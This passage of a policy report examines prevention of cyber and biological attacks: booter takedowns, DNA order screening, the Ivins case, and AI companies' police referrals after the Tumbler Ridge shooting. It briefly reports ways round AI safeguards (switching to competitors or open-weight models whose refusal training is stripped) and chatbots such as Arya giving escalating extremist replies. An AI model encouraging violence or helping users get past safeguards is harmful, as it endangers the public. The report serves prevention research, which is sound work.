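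The Netherlands offers a more intensive alternative called Hack_Right, which police and prosecutors developed for young people who have committed cybercrimes. It can replace part of the usual criminal process or add to it. Participants may work with a cybersecurity company, where they can use their skills legally. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* summarises an evaluation of the first 14 pilots, based on 28 interviews with the programme's designers, participants, and the people who referred or supervised them. The content varied between participants, and the evaluators recommended a firmer basis for the programme and more consistent delivery. Participants were more critical of the programme than supervisors, who were generally satisfied.

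The study, completed in 2021, examined the programme's design and delivery. It did not test whether participants reoffended less, and fourteen pilots would have been too few to show this. Hack_Right best suits young people who like solving technical problems. It has less to offer someone who bought a booter subscription to win a video game, because they may have no technical talent to redirect.

### Which offenders can these methods reach?

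Adverts and letters work best on people who are mistaken about the law or about their own anonymity. An advert can correct someone who thinks booters are legal. A letter shows a user that the police know his name, which may surprise a teenager who never tried to hide it. Both methods could become less effective as more people learn the facts. If few HackForums members still believe booters are legal, they will learn little from another advert about the law.

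A committed offender already knows that he is breaking the law, and police cannot easily send him a letter if he uses a false identity. He may not see the adverts either, because he doesn't need to search for a booter. Experiments with warning messages on computers that hackers had broken into suggest that warnings have a limited effect on such people. Moneva and Leukfeldt's review of these studies found that the messages did not reduce the number of intrusions but seemed to shorten them. Critics have pointed out that some of the intruders may have been automated programs, which a warning can't deter.

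Seizures and arrests can affect committed offenders without changing their minds. A seizure deprives an operator of money and customers, and an arrest can stop him from working. Many first-wave operators gave up after losing their sites, but those who returned were harder to drive out the second time. Fake sites may also affect experienced customers, who have to wonder whether the next booter is run by the police. Someone who runs his own attack tools would not have that worry.

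Vu and colleagues argued that turning denial-of-service attacks from a mass-market crime into a problem of skilled individuals would be a success. That would be a reasonable goal for attacks on video games and school websites, where most of the harm comes from the number of attacks, but it would not be enough for a crime in which one skilled person can do most of the damage.

### When a beginner no longer needs a booter or forum

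All these methods depend on a beginner going somewhere police can find. He searches for a booter and sees an advert, registers with one and leaves his details in its database, or joins a forum where someone warns him about the law. If he instead asks an AI model to help him write an attack program, he may do none of these things, and the police would have no seller to shut down or customer list to seize.

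Booters are harder to replace with AI than this suggests, because they sell the capacity to send a flood of traffic as well as the knowledge of how to do it. A chatbot's advice does not give a teenager's laptop that capacity. AI seems more likely to replace purchased tools in crimes that depend on code, such as the data theft from the Japanese internet cafes.

Hacking forums also provide social ties that a chatbot does not. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums, using a main sample of 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and reading about 3,200 of them closely. They found that AI mostly helped people who already had skills, while beginners got more use from ready-made scripts. Newcomers valued the forums' friendships and sense of identity as much as the technical knowledge. If that remains true,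 beginners will keep joining forums even when they no longer need lessons, and moderators or older members will still have a chance to influence them.

This finding has two limitations. Forum posts reveal little about beginners who learn from a chatbot and never join a forum, who are the people that police would be least able to reach. AI tools have also improved since the main sample ended, and the South Korean group's surge in break-ins came eight months after that. Its alleged ringleader's experience, however, fits the finding that skilled people gain the most.

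Hughes and colleagues also found signs that the safeguards on mainstream AI models were limiting harmful use. If a chatbot refuses to help a beginner, he may go back to searching for a ready-made tool and could still see a police advert while he searches. Safeguards could therefore help the older prevention methods keep working, as long as he doesn't switch to an open-weight model that will do what he asks.

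The greatest loss would be the early warning from minor offences. A teenager who buys a $20 subscription leaves a record while the harm is still small, and police can visit him before he tries anything worse. If AI lets him start with a serious intrusion, police may see no sign of his interest until the attack.

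## Could prevention aimed at people stop biological attacks?

Prevention aimed at people could plausibly stop some biological attacks, mainly by getting colleagues to notice and report a would-be attacker. Nobody has measured whether it does. Even a programme that worked as well as the better ones against street violence would leave a risk few governments could accept. Prevention of this kind can therefore only supplement safeguards that don't depend on judging anyone's intent, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

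Norms, reporting and deterrence have better prospects here than violence interrupters, who might never meet a potential attacker.

### The norm against biological weapons

Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It binds governments and has no inspectors. An individual is more likely to feel the norm against these weapons through the people they work with. Disapproval probably won't change the mind of someone who has decided to kill thousands. But that person may need a colleague's advice or a supplier's cooperation, and a colleague or supplier who shares the norm can refuse and raise the alarm.

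This protection is much weaker inside a group with its own norms. The Soviet Union kept thousands of scientists working on biological weapons after it joined the treaty, and the Rajneeshees who spread salmonella in Oregon lived among fellow believers.

The rarity of attacks is weak evidence of a strong norm against biological weapons, because the weapons are also hard to make. Better AI models may change little if moral revulsion has kept attacks rare, but they could remove the main obstacle if difficulty has. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with anthrax and botulinum toxin show that difficulty stopped at least one group that had no scruples.

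Codes of conduct can bring the norm to people who will never read the treaty. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* cites a code of ethics for amateur biologists in North America and Europe, and notes that treaty members aim to establish a code of conduct. A student can learn from a code what to do about something alarming, but an attacker can sign it too. Some amateurs also resent outside control. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* describes Meredith Patterson's "Biopunk Manifesto" of 2010, in which she accepted responsibility for her research but dismissed the precautionary principle as a paternalistic attempt to silence researchers. Disliking regulation might make someone slower to call the authorities about a friend, though it doesn't make them dangerous.

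The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, or iGEM, goes further than a code by checking each team's work. It began in 2004 and involves thousands of students a year, according to CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. Organisers and judges must review every team's materials and planned experiments. A safety and security committee also reviews them, and a commercial partner screens them for hazards. Students therefore learn early in their careers that other people will ask what they are making and why.

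The published accounts of iGEM's safety work describe the process but don't test its effects. Comparing participants with other students would reveal little about those effects, because people who volunteer for an international competition probably differ from those who don't. The organisers could get better evidence by randomly choosing which teams receive extra security training, then asking all the teams months later to respond to a realistic but suspicious request. That would show whether the training makes students more likely to refuse or report such requests, but not whether it prevents attacks.

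### The FBI and amateur biologists

In 2009 Edward You, an FBI agent trained as a biochemist, organised a synthetic biology conference in San Francisco, which he described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror*. He invited academics, companies, amateur biologists and agents from the FBI's local offices, each of which has a coordinator trained in biological and other unconventional weapons. The main purpose was to make sure anyone who saw something suspicious knew whom to call.

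According to a transcript on diyhpl.us, he told amateurs that the FBI could not keep up with the science, so security was up to them. He also urged them to contact their representatives in Congress about any legislation that would harm their work. People are more likely to contact an agent who helps them protect their hobby than one who appears only when something has gone wrong.

This approach is almost the reverse of violence interruption, where workers keep their distance from the police. It may suit amateur biologists because most of them have little to fear from an investigation. Edward You expected hostility at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, but recalled that the audience welcomed him and asked how they could help.

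The evidence that this outreach works comes mostly from his own recollections. Students once gave him a useful warning about a technology, that engineered yeast might someday let people brew opioids at home, but he gave no example of an amateur reporting a dangerous person. Such reports may exist and remain confidential. *Make your own laboratory* reports that amateur biologists in Germany said they had little or no contact with regulators, and that several wanted more. A survey in both countries could at least show whether American amateurs are more likely than German ones to know whom to call, and more willing to call.

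Focusing prevention on amateurs may also be a mistake. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats it as a myth that amateurs would supply bioterrorists with knowledge and equipment. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reports that discussions of the risk keep shifting to "biohackers", while policy tends to treat people inside established laboratories as legitimate. The person whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters worked in an army laboratory, though AI could make amateurs more capable.

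### The signs people missed in Bruce Ivins

After Ivins died in 2008, a federal judge authorised a panel of psychiatrists and other experts to study his medical records. The panel concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated -- and prevented" (Culp, 2013, *Lessons not learned*).

Most of the warning signs were in records that the Army was entitled to read. CBS News' *Panel* reports that about a year before the laboratory hired him in 1980, Ivins had revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist. He later gave her name on disclosure forms, but investigators never interviewed her or looked at her notes. He left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms but signed several waivers that would have let the Army obtain it. According to NTI, a non-profit security organisation, he wrote question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorders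 on clearance forms, and nobody followed up. Officials did not read letters from his therapists because the letters were long and hard to decipher. The panel believed that his history would have disqualified him from the clearance he needed to work with anthrax.

His colleagues knew much less. Ivins juggled at children's parties and wrote poems for people who were leaving the laboratory, and he told only his psychiatrists about the burglaries he had committed. The panel criticised colleagues who saw him deteriorate and reported nothing, even after he got a black eye in a drunken fall. This was in the final months of his career, more than six years after the letters. Their silence shows that laboratory staff can fail to report an obviously troubled colleague, but it isn't evidence that they could have stopped the attacks.

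The panel also had the advantage of hindsight. Many people with psychiatric histories never hurt anyone, and Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no panel member believed a bioterrorist profile exists.

Ivins denied sending the letters, and some colleagues maintained that he was innocent. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) examined the science behind the case at the FBI's request. Alice Gast, who chaired the review committee, said the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated", according to The Washington Times (2011). If Ivins was innocent, the Army still failed to check someone who should not have had access to anthrax, but checking him would not have prevented these attacks.

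### How closely should laboratories watch their staff?

Culp describes two official reviews, completed within a year of Ivins's identification, that favoured a "culture of responsibility" in laboratories. In such a culture, researchers discuss security openly, report worries about themselves and one another, and can temporarily give up access to pathogens without punishment or stigma. This resembles the help that street programmes offer, and it could work for someone who knows he is in trouble. It is less likely to reach someone who hides his intentions, as Ivins apparently did.

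The reviews rejected most intrusive checks for lack of evidence, but Culp pointed out that they offered little evidence for the approach they recommended. They warned that closer monitoring would drive talented scientists away and wrongly flag innocent ones. He replied that nuclear weapons workers widely accept such monitoring, that the Army already required periodic drug tests for its microbiologists, and that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory already required annual psychological assessments for its own. New federal rules in October 2012 required laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens to explain how they would grant and withdraw access, but left most of the judgement to the laboratories.

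The case for more checks is strongest for the few laboratories where one person could cause mass casualties. Ivins confided in his therapists, however, and scientists may stop confiding in anyone if they know that their employer will read their medical records, including therapists' notes.

The microbiologist Richard Ebright also favoured psychological assessments, along with video monitoring and a two-person rule, under which nobody works alone with the most dangerous pathogens. Under this rule, scientists can see what their colleagues are doing, and nobody has to guess who is unstable. It would take more staff time, and it would not help if both people were involved.

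### Deterring someone who expects to die or escape

The threat of punishment does not deter an attacker who expects to die, and it has less effect on one who expects to escape. According to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, the anthrax panel thought that a man who had repeatedly committed burglary without being caught would have had little difficulty mailing the letters unseen. Investigators took seven years to settle on Ivins.

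*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence. Better forensic science could help deter attacks, but only if potential attackers hear about it and believe it. An investigation that takes seven years and reaches a disputed conclusion does little to persuade them.

A person may also be easier to deter at some times than at others. In 2001 Ivins had a career to protect, so if he was responsible, a real prospect of exposure might have stopped him. By July 2008 he knew that prosecutors planned to indict him. The panel considered him homicidal in the last weeks of his life, and believed that only involuntary psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting. A threat of punishment may make matters worse when someone thinks he has already lost everything.

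An attacker who is willing to die still wants the attack to succeed. If he expects the police to arrest him beforehand, he may give up or switch to a gun or a bomb, which would usually kill far fewer people than a pandemic. The threat of prison can also deter accomplices who hope to survive, even if it doesn't deter him. AI weakens this deterrent if it lets him act without accomplices.

### What a 20 percent reduction would be worth

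Suppose that large biological attacks arrive at random, at an average rate of one every 50 years. The chance of at least one attack over a given number of years is:

1 − e^(−rate × years)

Over a decade, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18.1 percent. If prevention lowers the rate by 20 percent, the chance falls to 1 − e^(−0.16), or 14.8 percent.

The 20 percent figure comes from the more favourable studies of street violence and is only an illustration. No study supports it, or any other figure, for biological attacks. The rate of one attack in 50 years is also an assumption.

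| Scenario | Chance of an attack in 10 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| Prevention cuts the rate by 20% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| The same, plus a separate safeguard that halves the rate | 7.7% | 33.0% |
| AI doubles the original rate, and prevention cuts it by 20% | 27.4% | 79.8% |

The gain could easily justify the cost. The average number of attacks per decade would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. If each attack killed 10,000 people, prevention would save an average of 400 lives a decade. A $50 million-a-year programme would cost $1.25 million per life saved, which is cheap by the standards of most safety regulation.

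But a country that relied on this programme alone would still face about a one-in-seven chance of a catastrophic attack each decade, and a better-than-even chance of one within 50 years. To bring the ten-year risk below 1 percent, prevention would have to cut the rate of such attacks by about 95 percent. No method aimed at people has come close to a reduction that large in any field.

Attacks are also too rare for their number to show whether the programme is working. With one attack every 50 years in the comparison regions, the trial described earlier for terrorism programmes would take 17,700 years. Governments would have to judge the programme by its cost, its intrusiveness and indirect measures, such as whether staff report staged warning signs.

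### Screening DNA orders and customers

Researchers often order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check that customers are who they claim to be. The sequence check is the same however trusted or troubled the customer is, and the supplier doesn't need access to anyone's conversations. However, screening would have done little to stop someone like Ivins, who already worked with anthrax.

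American guidance on nucleic acid screening was voluntary when it began in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal funding and how an executive order reversed that in mid-2025. The order called for a replacement within months, but the White House did not issue one until 5 November 2026.

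Under the new U.S. policy described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

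One researcher's violation can also count against a whole institution. This resembles Boston's threat to act against an entire gang, and it gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff. This kind of pressure should work better on a university than on a lone attacker, because a university is easy to identify and has a lot to lose.

The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that would cover every supplier, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also called for mandatory screening. The British government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and member governments to become law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an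 inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports several biosecurity experts' views on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, saw the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, though he found some of its key terms too loose. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that people can obtain dangerous pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would save lives whether an outbreak was deliberate or natural.

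Screening software also has to keep up with AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening missed, then helped patch the gap.

Screening will remain imperfect even if its supporters meet their goals. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which supports screening. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Some suppliers would still let a dangerous order through, so it also wants to keep attackers from knowing which ones. This uncertainty is meant to deter them, much like the fake booters that British police set up.

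Screening can also help prevention aimed at people. Under the new American policy, flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. This gives investigators an early act to respond to before anyone gets hurt, which they otherwise lack in biology. Most flagged customers will presumably have a good explanation, but someone has to ask for it. Edward You, who worked on the 2010 guidance, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that he and his colleagues had done much less about customers' intentions than about what they ordered. A local agent who already knows the nearby laboratories could probably resolve many flagged orders with a phone call, and would have a specific reason to visit if the customer's answer made no sense.

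## Can AI companies intervene with users at risk?

The company that runs a chatbot may learn of a planned attack before any friend, colleague or DNA supplier does. It can then warn the user, close the account or call the police. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported users whose threats led to arrests, but nobody has measured how much violence such reports prevent. The evidence for automated warnings is better, though it comes from pornography websites and shows that many people ignore the warnings. These measures don't reach people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

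### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In a letter to the Canadian government, the company's vice president of global policy said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

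Van Rootselaar then used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

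OpenAI now says it would report the same account today. Its old criteria gave too much weight to whether a user had discussed a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, reviewers can find an imminent risk even if the user has not mentioned all three. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" earlier, so the revision seems to have begun before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have reported the account to the police in time had it reviewed its recent bans again.

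British Columbia is suing OpenAI. It alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused, and it argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these claims. The argument about the phone call is plausible because the police had information that OpenAI lacked. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the police knew about Van Rootselaar's mental-health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only her chats. Officers who saw all of this together might have acted, although the officers who found Axel Rudakubana on a bus with a knife also had good reason to act, and they took him home.

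Outsiders can't yet judge whether the reviewers decided reasonably, because OpenAI has not released the chats. It refused the province's request for them. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI also went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for related documents. The chats may eventually come out through lawsuits. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that these include seven from victims' families and another 30 from people such as school staff and students.

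### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood two months after the shooting:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do for signs that they are breaking the rules. Some match text or files against lists, and others use AI models to interpret what a user means.
2. A trained reviewer reads each flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns over time.
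3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, passes it on for closer review, or finds a violation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, who can appeal.
4. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against set criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones.
5. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

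The first step covers every user, so it reduces privacy and causes false alarms even though staff read only a small share of conversations.

Many worrying users will need a response somewhere between a ban and a police referral. A teacher in England with a similar worry about a pupil can refer him to Prevent, which might find him a mentor. OpenAI has few comparable options, though it has started to add some. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will also become more cautious with information that someone could misuse.

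Companies mostly set these thresholds themselves. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) explains that American law lets them volunteer user data to the authorities in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard. Most US states place some duty on therapists to warn or protect a person whom a patient threatens, and Fortune (2026) discusses whether the same logic could extend to AI companies. However, a therapist knows the patient's history and can ask questions before deciding, while a company's reviewer usually has only text. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, has called for a single national threshold in Canada. A legal duty would make companies more consistent, but CIGI warns that it would give them a strong incentive to report when in doubt.

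### What 200 referrals can show

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not reveal which countries received the referrals, how many involved threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations the referrals were based on. A rise in referrals could therefore mean more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these details.

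The company discloses more about other kinds of report. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Abuse images are much easier to identify than intentions because software can match a known image exactly, whereas a threat could be a plan, a joke or part of a novel.

At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would report just over 800 people a year out of hundreds of millions of users. Prevent receives about ten times as many referrals from England and Wales alone, partly because it accepts people long before they pose an imminent danger and can offer them something besides arrest. OpenAI's referrals are more like emergency calls and will usually miss people who are still drifting towards violence.

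### Two arrests in Florida

One of OpenAI's earlier referrals concerned a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he began telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026, and soon began writing about raping and killing his former girlfriend. According to 虎嗅网, one message described a plan to wait with flowers in the car park of her gym, then shoot her and himself if she would not take him back. He also told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats.

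OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. Deputies visited the woman, who had kept screenshots, and learned that he had been harassing her from a series of temporary phone numbers. They arrested him about six days after receiving the chats. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. He must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years, stay away from her, own no guns and complete a psychological programme.

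Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but the referral was useful because it led deputies to a woman who was already being stalked and gave them a reason to take her screenshots more seriously. Conditions were favourable, though, because he had named his target and set a deadline, and the deputies could check his words against evidence outside the chat.

The deputies received only his side of the conversation. A lawyer in Brazil has complained of the same omission in the case of his client, a farmer who spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed on chats in which he allegedly planned to kill his son. The lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty. Without ChatGPT's replies, investigators cannot tell whether a user developed a plan alone or followed the chatbot's suggestions.

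Anthropic also reports threats to the police. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages and a human team reviewed them before contacting law enforcement. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, and the case was still open in early October. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm.

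Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, of which about 42,000 succeeded. It does not give the number of referrals over violence.

The woman later told deputies that she used AI like a diary. People who think of a chatbot that way may tell it things they would hide from anyone else, which is why companies sometimes get such early warnings. Each publicised arrest gives other users a reason not to confide in a chatbot.

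Neither Florida case involved using AI as a weapon. Both users wrote about whom they wanted to hurt, but someone who wants malicious code or help with a pathogen doesn't need to mention a victim. Reviewers would have to infer intent from technical questions that security researchers and biologists also ask. Even if they guessed correctly, the police might not be able to find a user who gave a false identity.

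### Can a chatbot act as an interrupter?

Calling the police is a drastic response to someone who is angry but has no plan. ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company, is developing an alternative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use the company to direct users in crisis to human helplines. When an AI model detects a risk of self-harm, for example, ThroughLine matches the user with a nearby service from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

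In April 2026 the company's founder, former youth worker Elliot Taylor, said he wanted to extend this to people who show signs of violent extremism. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* reports that the tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental-health services. ThroughLine was discussing it with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after a gunman murdered 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand in 2019. The tool was in testing and had no release date.

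The service does not appear to have launched by December 2026. According to *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the service's intended partner has meanwhile published a test of how 11 chatbots handle users at risk of radicalisation.

ThroughLine's plan has some of the strengths of violence interruption. It would reach people while they were still talking about their grievances, start with conversation instead of punishment, and lead to practical help. A chatbot is also available at any hour, and Taylor said people in distress often tell chatbots things they would be too embarrassed to tell a person.

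But a chatbot has no standing with the user. Zale Hoddenbach could talk Martin Torres out of revenge partly because they had known each other in prison, and he knew what Torres's brother wanted. A chatbot has never given up a feud or served a sentence, and any claim that it had would be false. It also can't spend the day of a funeral with someone or notice that he has borrowed two guns. A helpline counsellor could have relevant experience, but would still usually be a stranger.

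Follow-up is the other large gap. Interrupters return to check on a dispute, while ThroughLine had not decided how its service would follow up or whether it would alert the authorities about dangerous users. Alerts might stop some attacks, but they would also give users a reason to distrust the service, just as gang members have reason to distrust an interrupter who talks to the police.

People who work in extremism prevention see a similar limit. In workshops and interviews described in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026), they agreed unanimously that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They feared that someone who received one badly timed message, or who discovered that the person they were talking to was an AI, could be permanently put off seeking help. Chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy have shown some promise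 in encouraging people to seek mental-health care, but researchers have barely tested them on extremism.

Ordinary chatbots already differ greatly in how they respond to extremist users. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue posed as such users in 180 conversations with ten systems, stopping each after ten exchanges. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that 162 of the 180 replies from Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, were higher-risk, including advice to buy guns. Mainstream systems gave such replies about once in 30, and most became riskier as a conversation went on. Claude was the only one that consistently calmed the conversation down. Because the study did not involve real extremists, it cannot show that a calmer reply makes anyone less dangerous.

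OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and it may suspend the account if this keeps happening. Taylor disagrees with this approach, and warned that when an AI shuts down a conversation about a crisis, nobody else knows it happened and the person may still have no support. Ending the chat makes sense if the user is extracting useful details for an attack, but if he is only venting, it removes a chance to direct him to someone who could help.

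### What automated warnings achieve

A company can warn users without knowing their names or having a relationship with them. The best trials of automated warnings come from efforts to stop people looking for child sexual abuse material. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, Jeremy Prichard and colleagues (2022) set up a honeypot, a decoy website for observing visitors. It appeared to offer pornography with performers who had only just reached adulthood, a legal substitute for abuse material, which the researchers could not ethically advertise.

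The researchers randomly assigned 419 visitors to see either no warning or one of four warnings. Some warnings described the harm that such pornography can do, and others mentioned the law or said that police could trace the visitor. About 73 percent of the unwarned visitors tried to enter the site, compared with about half of those who saw a warning. The warnings about the law and the police seemed to work best. In a second randomised trial by the same group, warnings also reduced attempts to enter a site that invited people to share sexual images.

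Random assignment makes these results stronger than the evidence on police adverts for booter customers. But the trials measured only one click on one site, and a visitor who turned back could have searched for similar material elsewhere.

In March 2022, two British charities, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, began testing a warning and a chatbot called reThink on people searching for actual child abuse material on Pornhub's UK site. When someone searched for a term linked to child abuse, the site warned that such material was illegal, and the chatbot offered to direct the user to a confidential helpline. Researchers at the University of Tasmania found that these searches declined over the next year and a half. In 82 percent of the sessions that triggered a warning, the user did not appear to search for abuse material again.

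The evaluation had no randomised comparison group, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline. Users could have moved to other sites or learned which words to avoid. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, but fewer than 500 people clicked through to the helpline's website. If the warnings worked, they probably did so by interrupting people and reminding them of the law rather than by leading them into treatment.

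A warning like the police adverts could plausibly deter a teenager who asks a chatbot to help him break into a school's network, but probably not a determined attacker. In the honeypot trial, about half of the warned visitors carried on, even though they were only following an impulse.

AI companies could randomly vary what a model tells users when it refuses a dangerous request, then compare how often each group tries again. One version could simply refuse, another could also mention the law, and a third could suggest a legal outlet such as a hacking competition. The results would apply mainly to curious and impulsive users, because determined attackers would be too few to measure and the most likely to switch to another service.

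### Where banned users go

A banned user loses a tool and learns that someone has noticed him, but nobody else finds out unless the company informs them. Van Rootselaar's ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised to get better at spotting people who return, but it can't stop them from using a competitor. One platform used a competitor when Claude refused its biology questions.

Extremists have switched platforms in response to bans before. A 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cited by Reuters, found that heavier moderation had led sympathisers of militant groups to move to less regulated services such as Telegram. An angry user who leaves ChatGPT for Arya would find a chatbot much more likely to encourage him.

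Even so, switching services takes effort, and some people don't bother. Denial-of-service attacks fell for weeks after HackForums closed its booter market, although customers could have gone elsewhere. A ban may also help if it stops an impulsive user or leaves a beginner with a weaker model. It does less against someone who has months to plan. Companies could share the details of banned users to make switching harder, but then people banned by mistake would also have trouble using other services.

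Users can avoid these interventions by running open-weight models themselves, because no company sees their questions. A developer can train such a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but a skilled user can often remove that training. As open-weight models improve, stricter rules at the large AI companies will have less effect on dangerous users.

Developers can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it made public in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The removal affects every copy of the model and requires no information about users.

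The reduction was small, however, and the new model is still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous one, which scored 33 percent. The reduction was probably small because a model that is good at programming can work out much of what was removed. Someone with enough skill could also train the public model on the removed material. Removing data might achieve more in biology if the dangerous details are specialised and hard to derive from general knowledge, but a hacking test can't show whether it would.

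## How much surveillance would prevention need?

Most prevention methods need someone to know a lot about a few people. An automated scan would have to inspect everyone's chats, and even a very accurate one would flag thousands of harmless users for each person planning an attack. Some people would accept the scanning and the false alarms if the alternative were a catastrophe, for reasons Bostrom gives in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis."

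### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

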